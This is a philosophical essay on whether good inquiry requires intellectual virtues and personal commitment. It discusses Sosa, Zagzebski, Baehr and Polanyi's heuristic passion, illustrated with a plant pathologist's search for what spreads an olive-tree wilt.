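# Intellectual virtues and personal commitment as requirements for good inquiry

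## What are intellectual virtues, and in what sense might inquiry require them?

Intellectual virtues are the qualities that make someone a good thinker or inquirer. Aristotle discussed them, and since about 1980 a movement called virtue epistemology has put them at the centre of the theory of knowledge. Loyola Marymount University's *Intellectual Virtues* gives a typical list, which includes curiosity, open-mindedness, courage and perseverance. Many of the philosophers who draw up such lists think that people without these traits inquire badly, or hardly inquire at all. The strength of this claim depends on what a virtue is and in what sense inquiry needs it.

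Suppose Marta, a plant pathologist, is studying a wilt that is killing olive trees along one stretch of coast. Her colleagues agree that the fungus responsible travels through the soil. Marta has noticed that the trees die in patches that jump across roads and dry riverbeds, and she suspects an insect. In her first summer, her insect traps leak. In the second, she catches thousands of leafhoppers and finds the fungus on none of them. In the third, a storm flattens half her test trees, and her funder declines to renew the grant. The head of her institute tells her that another year on insects will probably cost her the post. The patches are still unexplained, so she redesigns the traps for insects that fly at night and starts again.

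Marta shows curiosity in wanting to know why the patches jump. She shows tenacity, which much of the literature calls intellectual perseverance, by continuing the inquiry despite obstacles for as long as it deserves. She shows intellectual courage by continuing even though the work threatens her job. Nothing in the story establishes that she is right, and the insects may turn out to be harmless.

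Marta is engaged in inquiry, which is activity aimed at settling a question by looking for evidence, testing possible answers against it, and changing course when they fail. Good inquiry tends to produce true answers to questions worth asking. The definition leaves open whether the inquirer has to want the answer, because that is the point in dispute. An intellectual virtue is a stable quality of a thinker that promotes good inquiry or true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* starts from much the same definition and calls it uncontroversial, but it is so broad that it covers both Marta's courage and her eyesight.

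### With or without a motive

Virtue reliabilists accept that breadth and count any stable power that reliably yields truth as an intellectual virtue. *Intellectual virtue* (Battaly 2018) gives as examples reliable vision, a birdwatcher's skill at telling species apart, and open-mindedness. Ernest Sosa, whose 1980 paper *The Raft and the Pyramid* began the modern discussion, described a virtue as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*). His more careful version ties each virtue to an environment, a field of propositions and a set of conditions. A person has the virtue if, because of her inner nature, she would mostly reach the truth and avoid error within those limits. Marta's eye for diseased leaves is then a virtue with respect to olive trees, in daylight, on a coast she knows. John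 Greco, another leading reliabilist, also counts both inborn faculties and acquired habits as virtues.

Neither definition mentions what the person wants. Sosa does speak of aims, but they need not be intended. He assesses any performance with an aim by whether it succeeds, whether it shows competence, and whether it succeeds because of that competence. Knowledge is then belief that is true because the believer is competent. The same scheme covers an archer's shot and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a heartbeat, whose aim nobody intends.

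Virtue responsibilists require more of an intellectual virtue, which they take to be an acquired character trait that includes caring about truth or understanding. Lorraine Code coined the name in 1987, and it fits because people have some control over these traits and can be held responsible for them. James Montmarquet took the chief virtue to be epistemic conscientiousness, a desire to reach truth and avoid error. Because a fanatic can also have this desire, he added virtues to regulate it: impartiality towards other people's ideas, sobriety that keeps enthusiasts from accepting what the evidence does not support, and the courage to examine unpopular alternatives and persevere with the inquiry.

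Linda Zagzebski gave one of the most systematic accounts of intellectual virtue in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). Brogaard (2023) quotes her definition in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*: a virtue is "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" that combines a characteristic motivation to bring about some desired end with "reliable success" in doing so. In *What is Knowledge*, Zagzebski explains that this motivation is a lasting tendency to feel an emotion that guides the person's actions. The immediate end differs from one virtue to the next. An open-minded person, for instance, is disposed to be open to views that conflict with her own, and reliably succeeds. Most intellectual virtues also have truth as their final end.

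A virtue requires both a good motive and success in acting on it. In *Responses*, Zagzebski (2000) describes a man who means to be kind but is so inept that he repeatedly hurts people's feelings. She thinks he lacks the virtue of kindness despite his good intentions.

Jason Baehr keeps the motive requirement but drops the success requirement. On the responsibilist view, as Baehr (2023) describes it, a person's intellectual character depends on her psychological orientation towards goals such as knowledge and truth. According to the review of his book *The Inquiring Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines an intellectual virtue as a character trait that adds to its owner's personal intellectual worth because it involves a positive orientation towards such goods, an attitude he calls "love". Whether a trait leads to truth is partly luck, and Baehr does not think a person's worth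 can depend on luck. He requires only a reasonable belief that acting in this way is a reliable route to the goal.

Montmarquet had already used two examples to argue against defining virtue by reliability. If we learned that a demon had arranged things so that open-mindedness and care lead people into error, we would not conclude that Galileo had been intellectually vicious. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the universe, seems about as virtuous an inquirer as Einstein, though far less successful at reaching the truth. The demon example is easier for a reliabilist to answer than the Ptolemy example, because the reliabilist can say that reliability is always relative to an environment and that the demon has merely changed the environment.

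Marta might have a colleague, Paul, who runs the same trials with the same skill and persistence, but only because his contract pays a bonus for each completed trial. He doesn't care what spreads the wilt. If his habits are stable and reliably lead him to the truth, he has the virtues by Sosa's definition. Zagzebski and Baehr would say that he only behaves as if he had them, because he lacks the motive. If Marta cared as much as ever but was wrong about everything for thirty years, Zagzebski would also have to deny that she had the virtues, while Baehr would not.

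Greco used a case like Paul's to argue against Zagzebski that someone with a reliable cognitive character can have knowledge even without the right motive. Zagzebski replied that "machine-like reliability" in reaching the truth is not enough for knowledge, and that a savant who gives correct answers but can say nothing about how he reached them does not know them. She conceded that this was a clash of intuitions and hard to resolve. She also said that her theory was about human knowledge and that other intelligent species might have other virtues, so the theory supports arguments about non-human inquirers less than it may seem to.

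The two camps have since moved closer. Reliabilists now accept that character matters to knowledge, and Brogaard argues that Sosa's and Greco's views also commit them to a motive for truth. Greco had already given the motive an indirect role by requiring that a belief come from dispositions a person shows when she is motivated to believe what is true. Because the motive is used here to identify the dispositions, Paul seems to meet the requirement as long as he reasons the way truth-seekers do. Philosophers still dispute how much of the motive has to be present, and when.

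### Two kinds of requirement

Suppose that Marta's project really does need her tenacity. The need could still be of two very different sorts.

A constitutive requirement of inquiry is something without which an activity would not count as inquiry, or as good inquiry. A gift, similarly, requires a giver who parts with the thing willingly. If a neighbour takes a book from your shelf while you are out, he has the same book you might have given him for his birthday, but it is not a gift, and a better way of transferring the book would not make it one.

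A causal requirement is something that inquiry needs to succeed, but that another cause with the same effect could replace. Yeast, for example, makes dough rise by producing gas, but baking soda mixed with buttermilk produces gas too and could replace it.

If tenacity is like yeast, the inquiry needs it to keep the trials going for as long as they are worth running. A ten-year grant might do the same, as might a successor who takes over Marta's notebooks, and a post from which nobody could dismiss her would partly replace courage. Whether any of these substitutes is as good as the trait is then a matter for evidence. If wanting to know is like the giver's willingness, it has no substitute. A process without it might arrive at the same finding about the same insects, but it would be a lesser kind of inquiry or not inquiry at all. Good results from an inquirer without the trait would therefore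 count heavily against someone who thinks the trait irreplaceable as a cause, but not against a defender of the constitutive claim, who can accept every result and deny that anyone inquired. She must then explain what is missing when the findings are just as good. Baehr's answer is that a person who loves knowledge is the better for it, but this concerns the worth of the inquirer and does not settle whether the inquiry was any worse.

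Greco came close to the causal reading when he suggested that Zagzebski's virtues might be how human beings come to be reliable. He said this would be a fact about "the mechanics of cognition", not part of the conditions for knowledge. Fleisher (2017), in *Virtuous Distinctions*, draws a related distinction between constitutive and auxiliary competences. In Fleisher's example, Clara looks for her cat in the places where it tends to sleep and sees it on her computer keyboard. Her ability to recognise a cat by sight is a constitutive competence, because exercising it is part of what her knowledge consists in. Her ability to think of likely places is an auxiliary competence, because it put her in a position to know. Fleisher thinks that the character virtues get their distinctively epistemic value from their connection with constitutive competences.

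Sosa used the same thought to keep traits such as open-mindedness and courage out of the core of his theory. In *Responsibilist Virtues and the ‘Charmed Inner Circle’ of Traditional Epistemology*, Baehr (2016) lists and rejects Sosa's reasons, which are that the traits demand too much of a person's motives, are half ethical, and only put a person in a position to know. In *Character Virtues, Epistemic Agency, and Reflective Knowledge* (2015), he had urged Sosa to accept that the traits contribute to knowledge and do not merely enable it. According to Fleisher, Baehr argues for this partly through examples in which character best explains why someone reached the truth, including those of a patient biologist and a reporter who refused to be frightened off.

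All of this concerns knowledge, and the answer for inquiry may be different. Clara would have known where the cat was just as well if she had come across it while fetching a pen. Going from room to room made up most of her inquiry, but it is no part of her knowledge. This distinction also limits a standard objection to Zagzebski. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when the lights go out in your study at night, you know it at once, with no exercise of character. That is a good reason to doubt that all knowledge needs intellectual virtue, but it doesn't show that inquiry can do without it, because you weren't inquiring into anything.

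An inquiry might need virtuous acts without needing anyone who has the virtue. Zagzebski allows that a beginner can act from the right motive, do what an open-minded person would do, and reach the truth because of it, long before the habit has formed. Responsibilists still disagree about whether acts or traits should come first, and Matthews (2025), in *Should We Take Virtuous Acts as Evaluatively and Conceptually Primary?*, defends the trait-first view against one recent challenge. The question matters for Marta's case because four summers on one problem look more like the product of a settled trait than of a few good acts.

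### How much of an agent?

If inquiry needs a motive, it needs something that can have one. Agency comes in degrees, and the lowest is goal-directed behaviour. A system is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and to return to its course after a disturbance. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is goal-directed in this sense, though there is no reason to think it cares about the temperature. It brings the room to 20 degrees whether the room starts at 12 or 17, and does so again after somebody opens a window.

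An agent in a fuller sense has lasting aims of its own. A jay hides acorns in autumn and digs them up in winter. A retired teacher plans to walk every footpath in the county and resumes each spring. Both keep to an aim through long interruptions and take many smaller actions to achieve it.

A researcher whose career depends on the result also has a stake in the outcome. If the insects are harmless, Marta loses four years' work and probably her job. The boundaries are not sharp, since a jay that cannot find its acorns may starve, so it too has something at stake.

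Good eyesight and a good memory, reliabilists' favourite examples of intellectual virtues, require little or no personal commitment. The motivation Zagzebski describes seems to require at least lasting aims, and courage seems to require having something to lose. But someone can have a stake in an inquiry without having the right motive. Paul, for example, has his bonus at stake but does not care what is killing the trees.

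Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought inquiry requires both a motive and a personal stake. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he held that discovery depends on a scientist's passionate personal commitment to a problem, and he called the feeling that drives the search "heuristic passion".

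## What did Polanyi mean by heuristic passion, and why did he think discovery needs it?

Heuristic passion, as Polanyi described it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the feeling that a hidden truth is near and worth finding, and it drives the search for what nobody yet knows. It is one of the intellectual passions, which are drives that only understanding can satisfy. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, contrasts these with the bodily appetites, since eating a loaf leaves nothing for anyone else, whereas solving a problem produces something that can please other people too. Polanyi thought that intellectual passions also lead scientists to select the facts worth their attention and move discoverers to persuade others.

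In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), a passage from the book's sixth chapter, Polanyi wrote that the passions are "no mere psychological by-product" and that they perform a logical function science cannot do without. He was rejecting the usual view of his time, that scientists' excitement made no difference to the science. His claim makes passion a constitutive requirement of discovery, but several of his arguments support only the causal claim that passion is how human beings manage to discover things.

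### Choosing what is worth knowing

Marta could fill her notebooks with accurate facts that nobody would want, such as the weight of each pebble on her stretch of coast, the number of leaves on every olive tree and the colour of each passing car. Polanyi held that only a tiny fraction of all knowable facts interest scientists, and that their passion guides them to those facts. A scientist's thrill at a discovery amounts to an assertion that the fact is precious to science, and this assertion can be right or wrong.

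*Personal Knowledge* limits the role of feeling by naming three things that give a result scientific value: its accuracy, its bearing on the rest of the science, and the interest its subject has for us apart from the science. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so zoology can be less precise than physics because animals fascinate people. Accuracy on its own counts for little. Theodore Richards won the 1914 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for measuring atomic weights more exactly than anyone before him. Chemists then learned that most elements are mixtures of atoms of different weights, and by 1932 Frederick Soddy was comparing such measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. Polanyi used the story to show that exact and undisputed figures can lose their interest. It also shows that a whole profession can care about the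 wrong thing and be corrected by a discovery rather than by a finer feeling.

Polanyi's main argument that inquiry needs passion starts from this problem of selection. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Of all the facts that inquirers could establish, only a tiny fraction are of value to science.
2. A formal procedure for testing claims can show that something is true, but not that it is worth knowing.
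3. To discover anything of value, inquirers therefore need something besides such a procedure: a scale of interest and plausibility, which tells them what questions to ask, which ideas to uphold against apparent counter-evidence, and which apparent connections to dismiss.
4. Only a feeling for intellectual beauty can supply this scale, because nobody can define such beauty dispassionately.
5. An inquiry without intellectual passion would therefore lack the scale and "spread out into a desert of trivialities".

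Premise 3 is that inquiry needs a scale of interest, and premise 4 is that only feeling can supply one. The need for a scale is hard to deny. Polanyi liked to illustrate it with a letter to *Nature* reporting that the gestation periods of various animals, from rabbits to cows, were whole multiples of pi. The figures fitted well, but no biologist took them seriously.

The same letter is a problem for the claim about feeling. Multiples of pi are only about 3.14 apart, so any number of days is within 1.6 of one. For an animal that carries its young for nine months, that is an error of less than one per cent. A reader can dismiss the letter for this reason without any feeling for beauty. Polanyi could reply that such reasons eventually run out. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he held that no rules account for how people find a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that there are no firm rules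 for verifying or refuting the proposed solution.

Even if Polanyi was right about the rules, it doesn't follow that people need feeling to judge which leads are worth pursuing, because they often feel little when making judgements that they cannot reduce to rules. A retired journal editor may pick the one important paper out of twenty with little excitement. Paul, who runs his trials for the bonus, could have learned which leads deserve a season's work by working beside Marta.

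A defender of Polanyi would answer that the editor and Paul borrowed their scale from people who did care, and that the scale wouldn't exist if nobody had ever found anything interesting. This is a good answer, but it shows only that somebody's interest has to enter an inquiry at some point, perhaps through a teacher or a tradition, and not that each inquirer has to feel it.

### The gap that no rule crosses

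Polanyi (1957), in *Problem Solving*, a paper he largely reused in *Personal Knowledge*, distinguished two ways of looking for an answer. One is to check every possibility. If he had lost his fountain pen, he could search his flat inch by inch and be sure of finding it. Some puzzles can be solved the same way, but it can take a very long time. Alan Turing calculated that a common puzzle with sliding squares has 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Inspecting one a minute, day and night, would take about 40 million years (Polanyi's footnote has 4 million, apparently a slip).

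Polanyi thought a discoverer has to cross a "logical gap" between what she knows and what she is looking for, and that no definite rules lead across it. He therefore did not count a systematic search as discovery, even when it succeeds. For the same reason, he set aside the then-new idea of a machine that learns by keeping whatever worked in random trials.

His argument for this restriction is weak. He pointed out that solving a problem is irreversible, because the solver can never be puzzled by it again, whereas anyone can trace a rule-governed procedure back to its beginning and repeat it. But this compares the solver's state of mind with the repeatability of a procedure. The man who searches his flat inch by inch also ends up knowing where his pen is, and can no more return to his earlier puzzlement than Archimedes could. He can repeat the search, but a mathematician can also repeat the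 steps of a proof that came to her in a flash. Polanyi's claim that rule-following never yields discovery therefore rests mostly on how he chose to use the word "discovery".

His description of how people cross the gap is more persuasive. Polanyi called obsession with one's problem "the mainspring of all inventive power" and quoted the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who told his pupils to get up with their problem, breakfast with it, take it to the laboratory and dream about it. The obsession continues even when attention is elsewhere. A chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler tried and failed to make a tool for reaching some bananas, gave up, and played with a companion for about ten minutes. Then it caught sight of a stick fixed to the roof of the cage, went for it at once, and pulled the bananas in. Polanyi concluded that the ape had kept the problem at the back of its mind.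 The mathematician George Polya, whose books Polanyi drew on heavily, thought that only problems we passionately want to solve come back improved after a rest.

Passion supplies energy, though a salary or a deadline might supply some of that too. Polanyi's more distinctive claim is that passion also gives direction. A student working on a mathematical problem senses that she is getting nearer to the solution, much as we feel a forgotten name coming back to us. This sense biases her guesses towards the right answer. Polanyi thought that without it she would guess at random and get nowhere.

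The comparison with a forgotten name is less helpful than it looks. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, you already know it, so it is not very surprising that you can tell you are close, but nobody already knows the solution to an open problem. Polanyi's best evidence is that good mathematicians clearly guess better than chance, but their training could explain this whether or not they feel themselves getting closer to a solution.

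Polanyi returned to the question in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), using a puzzle from Plato's dialogue *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, you have no problem, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it, so nobody can search for the solution to a problem. Plato answered that the soul remembers what it learned in earlier lives, while Polanyi answered that we know more than we can tell. An inquirer can sense that certain facts belong together before she can say how, and this unspoken knowledge, which Polanyi called tacit, lets her search for something she cannot yet describe. Polanyi took Polya's advice to look at the unknown to mean that readers should look at what they already know and treat it as a set of clues. Marta treats the patches of dying trees, the roads and the dry riverbeds this way.

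For many problems, the puzzle has a simpler solution, which is that you can know a description of what you want without knowing what fits it. In Polanyi's own example of a crossword clue, the solver wants a word of a certain length for something badly needed in the Sahara, and will recognise it when she gets it. Similarly, Marta wants whatever carries the fungus across a road. Polanyi's argument is more convincing about the stage before anyone has framed the question. Marta's colleagues had looked at the same trees and seen nothing odd. She thought the patches needed explaining before she had any description of an answer, and it is reasonable to say that she had sensed something she could not yet put into words.

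But tacit knowledge need not be passionate. Polanyi connected the two through his view that a problem is "an intellectual desire". He argued that something is a problem only for someone whom it worries. A chess position is not a problem for a chimpanzee, to whom it means nothing, and may not be one for a great master, who may see the answer at once. This is the closest Polanyi came to showing that nobody can search for an answer without wanting it, but it depends on a narrow use of the word "problem". If the institute paid Paul to find out what crosses the roads, he would be looking for an answer nobody knew, and he might find it even if his motive was his bonus.

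### Persuasion and commitment

A discoverer who has crossed a logical gap cannot lead others across it by steps they already accept, because there were no such steps. She has to win them over to a new way of seeing things. Polanyi held that the passion that drove her search now becomes a passion to persuade. He thought we suffer when others ignore a vision to which we have committed ourselves, because their disbelief stirs doubt in us, and so the vision "must conquer or die". Rutledge's *Conquer or Die* takes its title from this phrase.

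Rutledge collects Polanyi's reasons why established theories are hard to dislodge. Scientists can answer a challenge to one belief by drawing on others not then in question. They can stretch a theory to cover almost any awkward fact. They can also deny a rival theory the hearing it needs to gain support. One of Polanyi's examples is Hermann Kolbe's 1877 attack on the young Jacobus van 't Hoff, who had correctly proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Kolbe, an eminent German chemist, mocked him as a fantasist from a veterinary school.

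It is less clear that discovery needs this passion. Gregor Mendel had made his discovery by 1866, when he published his experiments on peas, even though hardly anyone took notice until 1900. Advocacy is needed to cause a discovery to become part of science, but the advocate can be someone other than the discoverer. Polanyi could reply that Mendel at least offered his results to everyone, and that this part of Polanyi's account does not depend on success.

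When Marta says that an insect carries the wilt, she makes the claim with what Polanyi called universal intent. She holds that anyone who examined the evidence properly ought to agree with her, though she doesn't know whether they will. By contrast, a man at a roulette table who says he feels lucky is reporting his own state, and doesn't think you are mistaken if you feel unlucky. Gulick quotes Polanyi's distinction between "established universality" and "universal intent", the second being all that a scientist can offer.

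Commitment, in Polanyi's sense, is staking oneself on such a claim while knowing it could be false. It is personal because somebody has to make the claim and answer for it, and universal because the claim is about how things are for everyone. It is meant to differ from private conviction because the person submits to requirements she recognises as independent of herself. Lewin, in *The Problem of Objectivity in Post-critical Philosophy*, quotes Polanyi's statement that commitment saves personal knowledge from being "merely subjective".

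Universal intent separates a scientific claim from a matter of taste, but it doesn't separate scientists from anyone else who makes a statement. A person who tells you the bus leaves at nine means that it leaves at nine for everybody, and Paul's trial reports have universal intent too. Marta has also staked four summers and her job on her claim. Polanyi had written in *Problem Solving* that a scientist stakes his whole professional life, bit by bit, on his leaps across the gap. Marta's stake shows how seriously she takes the claim, but not whether it is true.

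### Kepler's two harmonies

In 1618 the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that the square of the time a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the sun, a rule now called his third law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.86 years, and both 5.2 cubed and 11.86 squared come to about 141. Polanyi quoted Kepler's announcement, "nothing holds me; I will indulge my sacred fury", and took this outburst as an assertion that the facts were of immense interest and would remain so for as long as knowledge lasts. He thought the centuries since had proved Kepler right.

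A longer version of Kepler's announcement also seems to fit what Polanyi wrote about a growing sense of nearness. Famulare (2024), in *On Kepler and scientific ephiphany*, takes it from Arthur Koestler's *The Sleepwalkers*, which he admires but considers flawed as history. In this version, Kepler describes a first glimmer of dawn eighteen months earlier, daylight three months earlier, and full sun only a few days before. He already knew the outcome when he wrote this.

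Kepler had been just as delighted once before. In 1596 he published an explanation of why there were exactly six planets and what set their spacing. Geometry allows only five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, and he fitted one into each of the five gaps between the planets' spheres. The fit was close enough to be exciting. He placed the cube between Saturn and Jupiter. A sphere that fits inside a cube has 0.577 times the radius of one that fits around it, and Jupiter's mean distance from the sun is about 0.54 times Saturn's. Kepler never gave up the scheme, and he republished it in 1621, after finding the third law. In 1781 William Herschel discovered a seventh planet, Uranus, which the scheme had no room for.

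Polanyi could accept all of this. He held that intellectual passions may be right or wrong, and a faculty that sometimes errs can still be indispensable, as eyesight is. But we trust our eyes because we can check them, by touching the thing or asking someone else to look. Kepler could not tell from his feeling for harmony which harmony was real. He did better where he let observation overrule him. He rejected a circular orbit for Mars because it missed Tycho Brahe's measurements by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the full moon's width, and this led him to the ellipse.

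Kepler's case supports Polanyi's claim that passion sustains a search. The love of mathematical order that led Kepler to his theory of the solids also kept him looking for some twenty years, until he found the third law. The case is mixed evidence that passion points towards the truth, since the theory of the solids was wrong and the third law was right.

### The crank and the chemist

Kepler made a real discovery, but someone can have the same passion without making one. Suppose that Victor, who lives near Marta's test plots, is certain that mobile-phone masts are killing the olive trees. He thinks about the problem even over breakfast, as Pavlov advised. He feels he is getting closer every week, has spent his savings on field meters, and insists that anyone who looked honestly at his maps would agree. He has both heuristic passion and commitment with universal intent.

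Polanyi's psychology of discovery makes Victor harder to exclude. Polanyi held that a discovery "or supposed discovery" always comes with the conviction that it is true, because the craving that prompted it leads the discoverer to accept it in advance. Writers sympathetic to Polanyi recognise the danger. The Polanyi Society's journal reviewed Donovan Schaefer's *Wild Experiment*, which builds on his account of emotion in science and treats conspiracy theories as a pathological form of intellectual passion.

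Lewin tries to distinguish good inquirers from cranks by their state of mind. He uses "emotion" for a feeling that sweeps people along, and "passion" for one that draws them towards what they love but leaves them observant and cautious. On this view, Victor's feeling is emotion. This may well describe the difference, but Victor would say that he is the observant one, and the description attributes much of the good inquirer's success to caution. Montmarquet, faced with his fanatic, added virtues such as sobriety to regulate the desire for truth. Polanyi relied mainly on other scientists to regulate it, and he knew from experience that this could do harm.

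As a young man in Hungary, Polanyi worked out a theory of adsorption, the process by which gas clings to the surface of a solid, as poisonous vapours cling to the charcoal in a gas mask. He supposed that the solid attracts gas molecules from a distance, more weakly the farther away they are, so that the gas thickens into a layer many molecules deep. Irving Langmuir held that the molecules stick to the surface in a layer only one molecule deep, but Polanyi had not heard of this theory when he developed his own. After the First World War he moved to Germany and defended his theory before leading scientists in the field, including Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein. They thought he had disregarded what physicists knew about matter. Physicists then recognised only electrical forces between atoms, and those could not act as his theory required.

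Langmuir's account went into the textbooks. In 1930 Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain a general attraction between atoms of the kind Polanyi's theory needed, but most chemists still took little interest for years.

Polanyi must have needed some courage in Berlin, but distance also helped him. A student in Haber's institute would have heard the objection in his first week and would have needed much more courage to begin. Polanyi's ignorance of the field partly took the place of courage, so at this stage courage looks like a causal requirement that something else can substitute for.

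Polanyi told the story in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963), published in *Science*, and sided with those who had rejected him. He called the authority of current scientific opinion indispensable, although its dangers are "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". Scientists hear far more strange claims than they could test. Unless they presume that evidence against the accepted picture is probably mistaken, they will spend their careers investigating claims about phone masts. But they have no rule for telling in advance which strange claims are good, so a presumption strong enough to make them dismiss Victor's idea will sometimes make them dismiss a good one like Polanyi's. A defence of his position at Mars Hill Audio adds that even Max Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance, and concludes that scientists must risk such mistakes.

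Polanyi also argued that calling a claim probable expresses a commitment, just as calling it certain does, and that both go beyond the evidence. He therefore rejected the excuse that scientific opinion does little harm when it is wrong because scientists claim only that it is probable.

Polanyi had no obvious motive for defending the scientists who rejected his theory, which makes his defence more impressive. But events had largely vindicated him by the time he wrote it, and those whose good theories never recovered have no chance to write such articles. Chemists could also have exercised less authority without giving it up entirely, by presuming that he was wrong while teaching his theory as a minority view. The details also count against one of his own claims. Haber and Einstein gave a reason for rejecting the theory, and London explained why that reason no longer held. Anyone who knew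 enough physics could follow both arguments, whatever they felt about the beauty of either theory.

### Subjectivism and elitism

Alan Musgrave, a philosopher in Karl Popper's school, argued against subjectivism about knowledge in his 1969 doctoral thesis, *Impersonal Knowledge*. On the Popperian view, how well the evidence supports a theory depends on the theory and the evidence, not on anyone's commitment to the theory. Polanyi agreed that truth does not depend on us. He thought even the most original discoverers must assume they are merely revealing what is already there. But in *Problem Solving* he wrote that a formal proof "proves nothing until it induces the tacit conviction that it is binding".

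A proof can be valid even if nobody has read it or been persuaded by it. Polanyi and the Popperians disagree less about discovery than the word "subjectivism" suggests, since Popperians accept that scientists can get their ideas from passion, dreams or anything else. They disagree about whether passion should also play a part in appraising those ideas, and on that question the adsorption story favours the Popperians.

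According to Rutledge, other critics read *Personal Knowledge* as radical relativism. On their reading, a gap divides every framework from its rivals and people have to believe a framework before they can understand it, so nobody can compare two frameworks fairly. Rutledge replies that Polanyi cannot have thought the gaps impassable, because his favourite examples are successful reforms and revolutions in science. He attributes the emphasis on obstacles to Polanyi's quarrel with positivists who wanted to keep passion out of science. This reply shows that scientists change their minds, but a relativist can accept that and deny that they do so for good reasons. A defender of Polanyi therefore needs cases like London's, in which readers can examine the reason.

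Imre Lakatos, another philosopher who had worked with Popper, classed Polanyi among the elitists. If only people with a trained sense of scientific value can tell good science from bad, neither outsiders nor dissenting scientists have a standard to appeal to when the trained people go wrong. Part of Polanyi's answer was that the authority does not belong to a small group at the top. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared the free cooperation of independent scientists to an economy, which is a claim about research communities more than about their members. Lewin adds that on Polanyi's account a teacher's authority should eventually disappear, because students rely more on their own judgement of nature as they mature. Lewin is not fully satisfied with this answer, because the training that enables scientists to see some things may keep them from seeing others, and people who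 share a training may agree because they share a delusion.

Lakatos preferred a standard that outsiders could apply without sharing a scientist's passion. Scientists work in research programmes, long series of related theories, and a programme is doing well if it keeps predicting new facts that turn out to be true. Lakatos conceded that this verdict comes late. A programme that has been failing for years may still recover, and he offered no rule for when to give one up. Marta, about to start her fourth summer with no carrier and no grant, has almost no record of success to judge by. She can still take her sense that the answer is close as a reason to go on, as Victor can with his.

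## Are curiosity, tenacity and intellectual courage dispositions to pursue goals persistently?

Marta and Victor both return to their problems after every setback. A homing torpedo behaves similarly. If the noise of whales draws it off course, it turns back towards its target ship when the noise fades. If curiosity, tenacity and courage are only this kind of behaviour on a larger scale, they require only the lowest degree of agency. Whether they are depends on what goal each trait contains and whether anything is left of the trait without that goal.

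### How to tell that something has a goal

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour, so that one definition would cover bacteria and torpedoes as well as people. In 1953 R. B. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the criterion, meaning the tendency to reach the goal from many starting points and by different routes. Ernest Nagel later also required persistence, the tendency to return after a disturbance to a course that leads to the goal.

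Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that one of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood. The body keeps it at about 90 per cent, whether someone has just eaten a salty meal or drunk a litre of tea.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, devised measures of both conditions and tested them on bacteria swimming towards a chemical and on a person following a trail of heat. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance something moves towards its goal. If a bacterium can only go left or right, chance would take it towards the sugar on 50 moves out of 100, so a bacterium that goes that way on 70 is doing better than chance. They measure plasticity by how much longer the journey gets when the start is farther away. Something that heads straight for its goal travels one extra centimetre for each centimetre added to the distance,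 and something that travels five is less plastic. Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

They also warn that researchers who study random movement use "persistence" to mean the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is persistent only in that sense. People can be persistent in either sense. Someone who has run the same experiment every week for thirty years may only be continuing in the same direction, without pursuing a goal.

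Some things that don't seem to have goals meet the two conditions. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there if you flick it. Nagel added another condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha finds that condition somewhat obscure. Okasha also doubts that goal-directed things form a natural class, and considers whether people project goals onto nature. Lee and McShea avoid the problem by using their measurements only to compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

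Inquiry raises a different difficulty, which Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959. People have spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone, but it does not exist, so no signal from it could have corrected their course. Marta's insect may not exist either. But her goal, properly described, is to know what carries the fungus. Evidence can steer her towards that goal, and she can reach it even if the carrier turns out to be a pruning saw.

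Neither condition covers when to stop. In *Mistakes in action* (2025), Hill, Oderberg and colleagues argue that goal-directed action can go wrong by beginning or ending too early or too late. A bird gathers sticks until the nest is fit to protect eggs, and then stops. It is dangerous for blood not to clot after an injury, or to clot without one. An inquirer who always got back on course and never stopped would be perfectly persistent, but she might waste her life on inquiries she should have ended.

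Observers can also use disturbances to find out which goal a thing has. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright about plankton that move up and down in the water each day. By shining artificial lights on them, experimenters can see that they move so as to keep the brightness around them roughly constant, although they probably benefit from this because it keeps them away from predators. The same method works on Paul, who runs trials for the bonus. As long as the trials that earn the bonus also help to find the answer, he and Marta behave alike. If the institute began to pay more for short trials that could settle nothing, Paul would switch to them and Marta would not. His behaviour is persistent and plastic with respect to the bonus, and only seemed to be directed at the answer.

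So a difference in motive can show up in behaviour, but only where the incentives favour different actions. If Paul's employer had paid him for exactly the steps that someone who wanted the answer would take, no experiment on his work would have revealed his motive.

### Curiosity

Curiosity seems the easiest of the three traits to describe as having a goal. In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) argues that it is a desire whose content is a question and which only knowledge can satisfy.

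Most desires are desires that something be the case. A thirsty man wants it to be the case that he drinks some water. By analogy, a curious woman would want it to be the case that she knows something. Whitcomb rejects this because small children and animals seem to be curious without having any concept of knowledge. He thinks their curiosity is directed at a question, such as "What's in there?", and requires only that they can think about the things the question concerns. He adds that we express a belief by stating it and express curiosity by asking a question.

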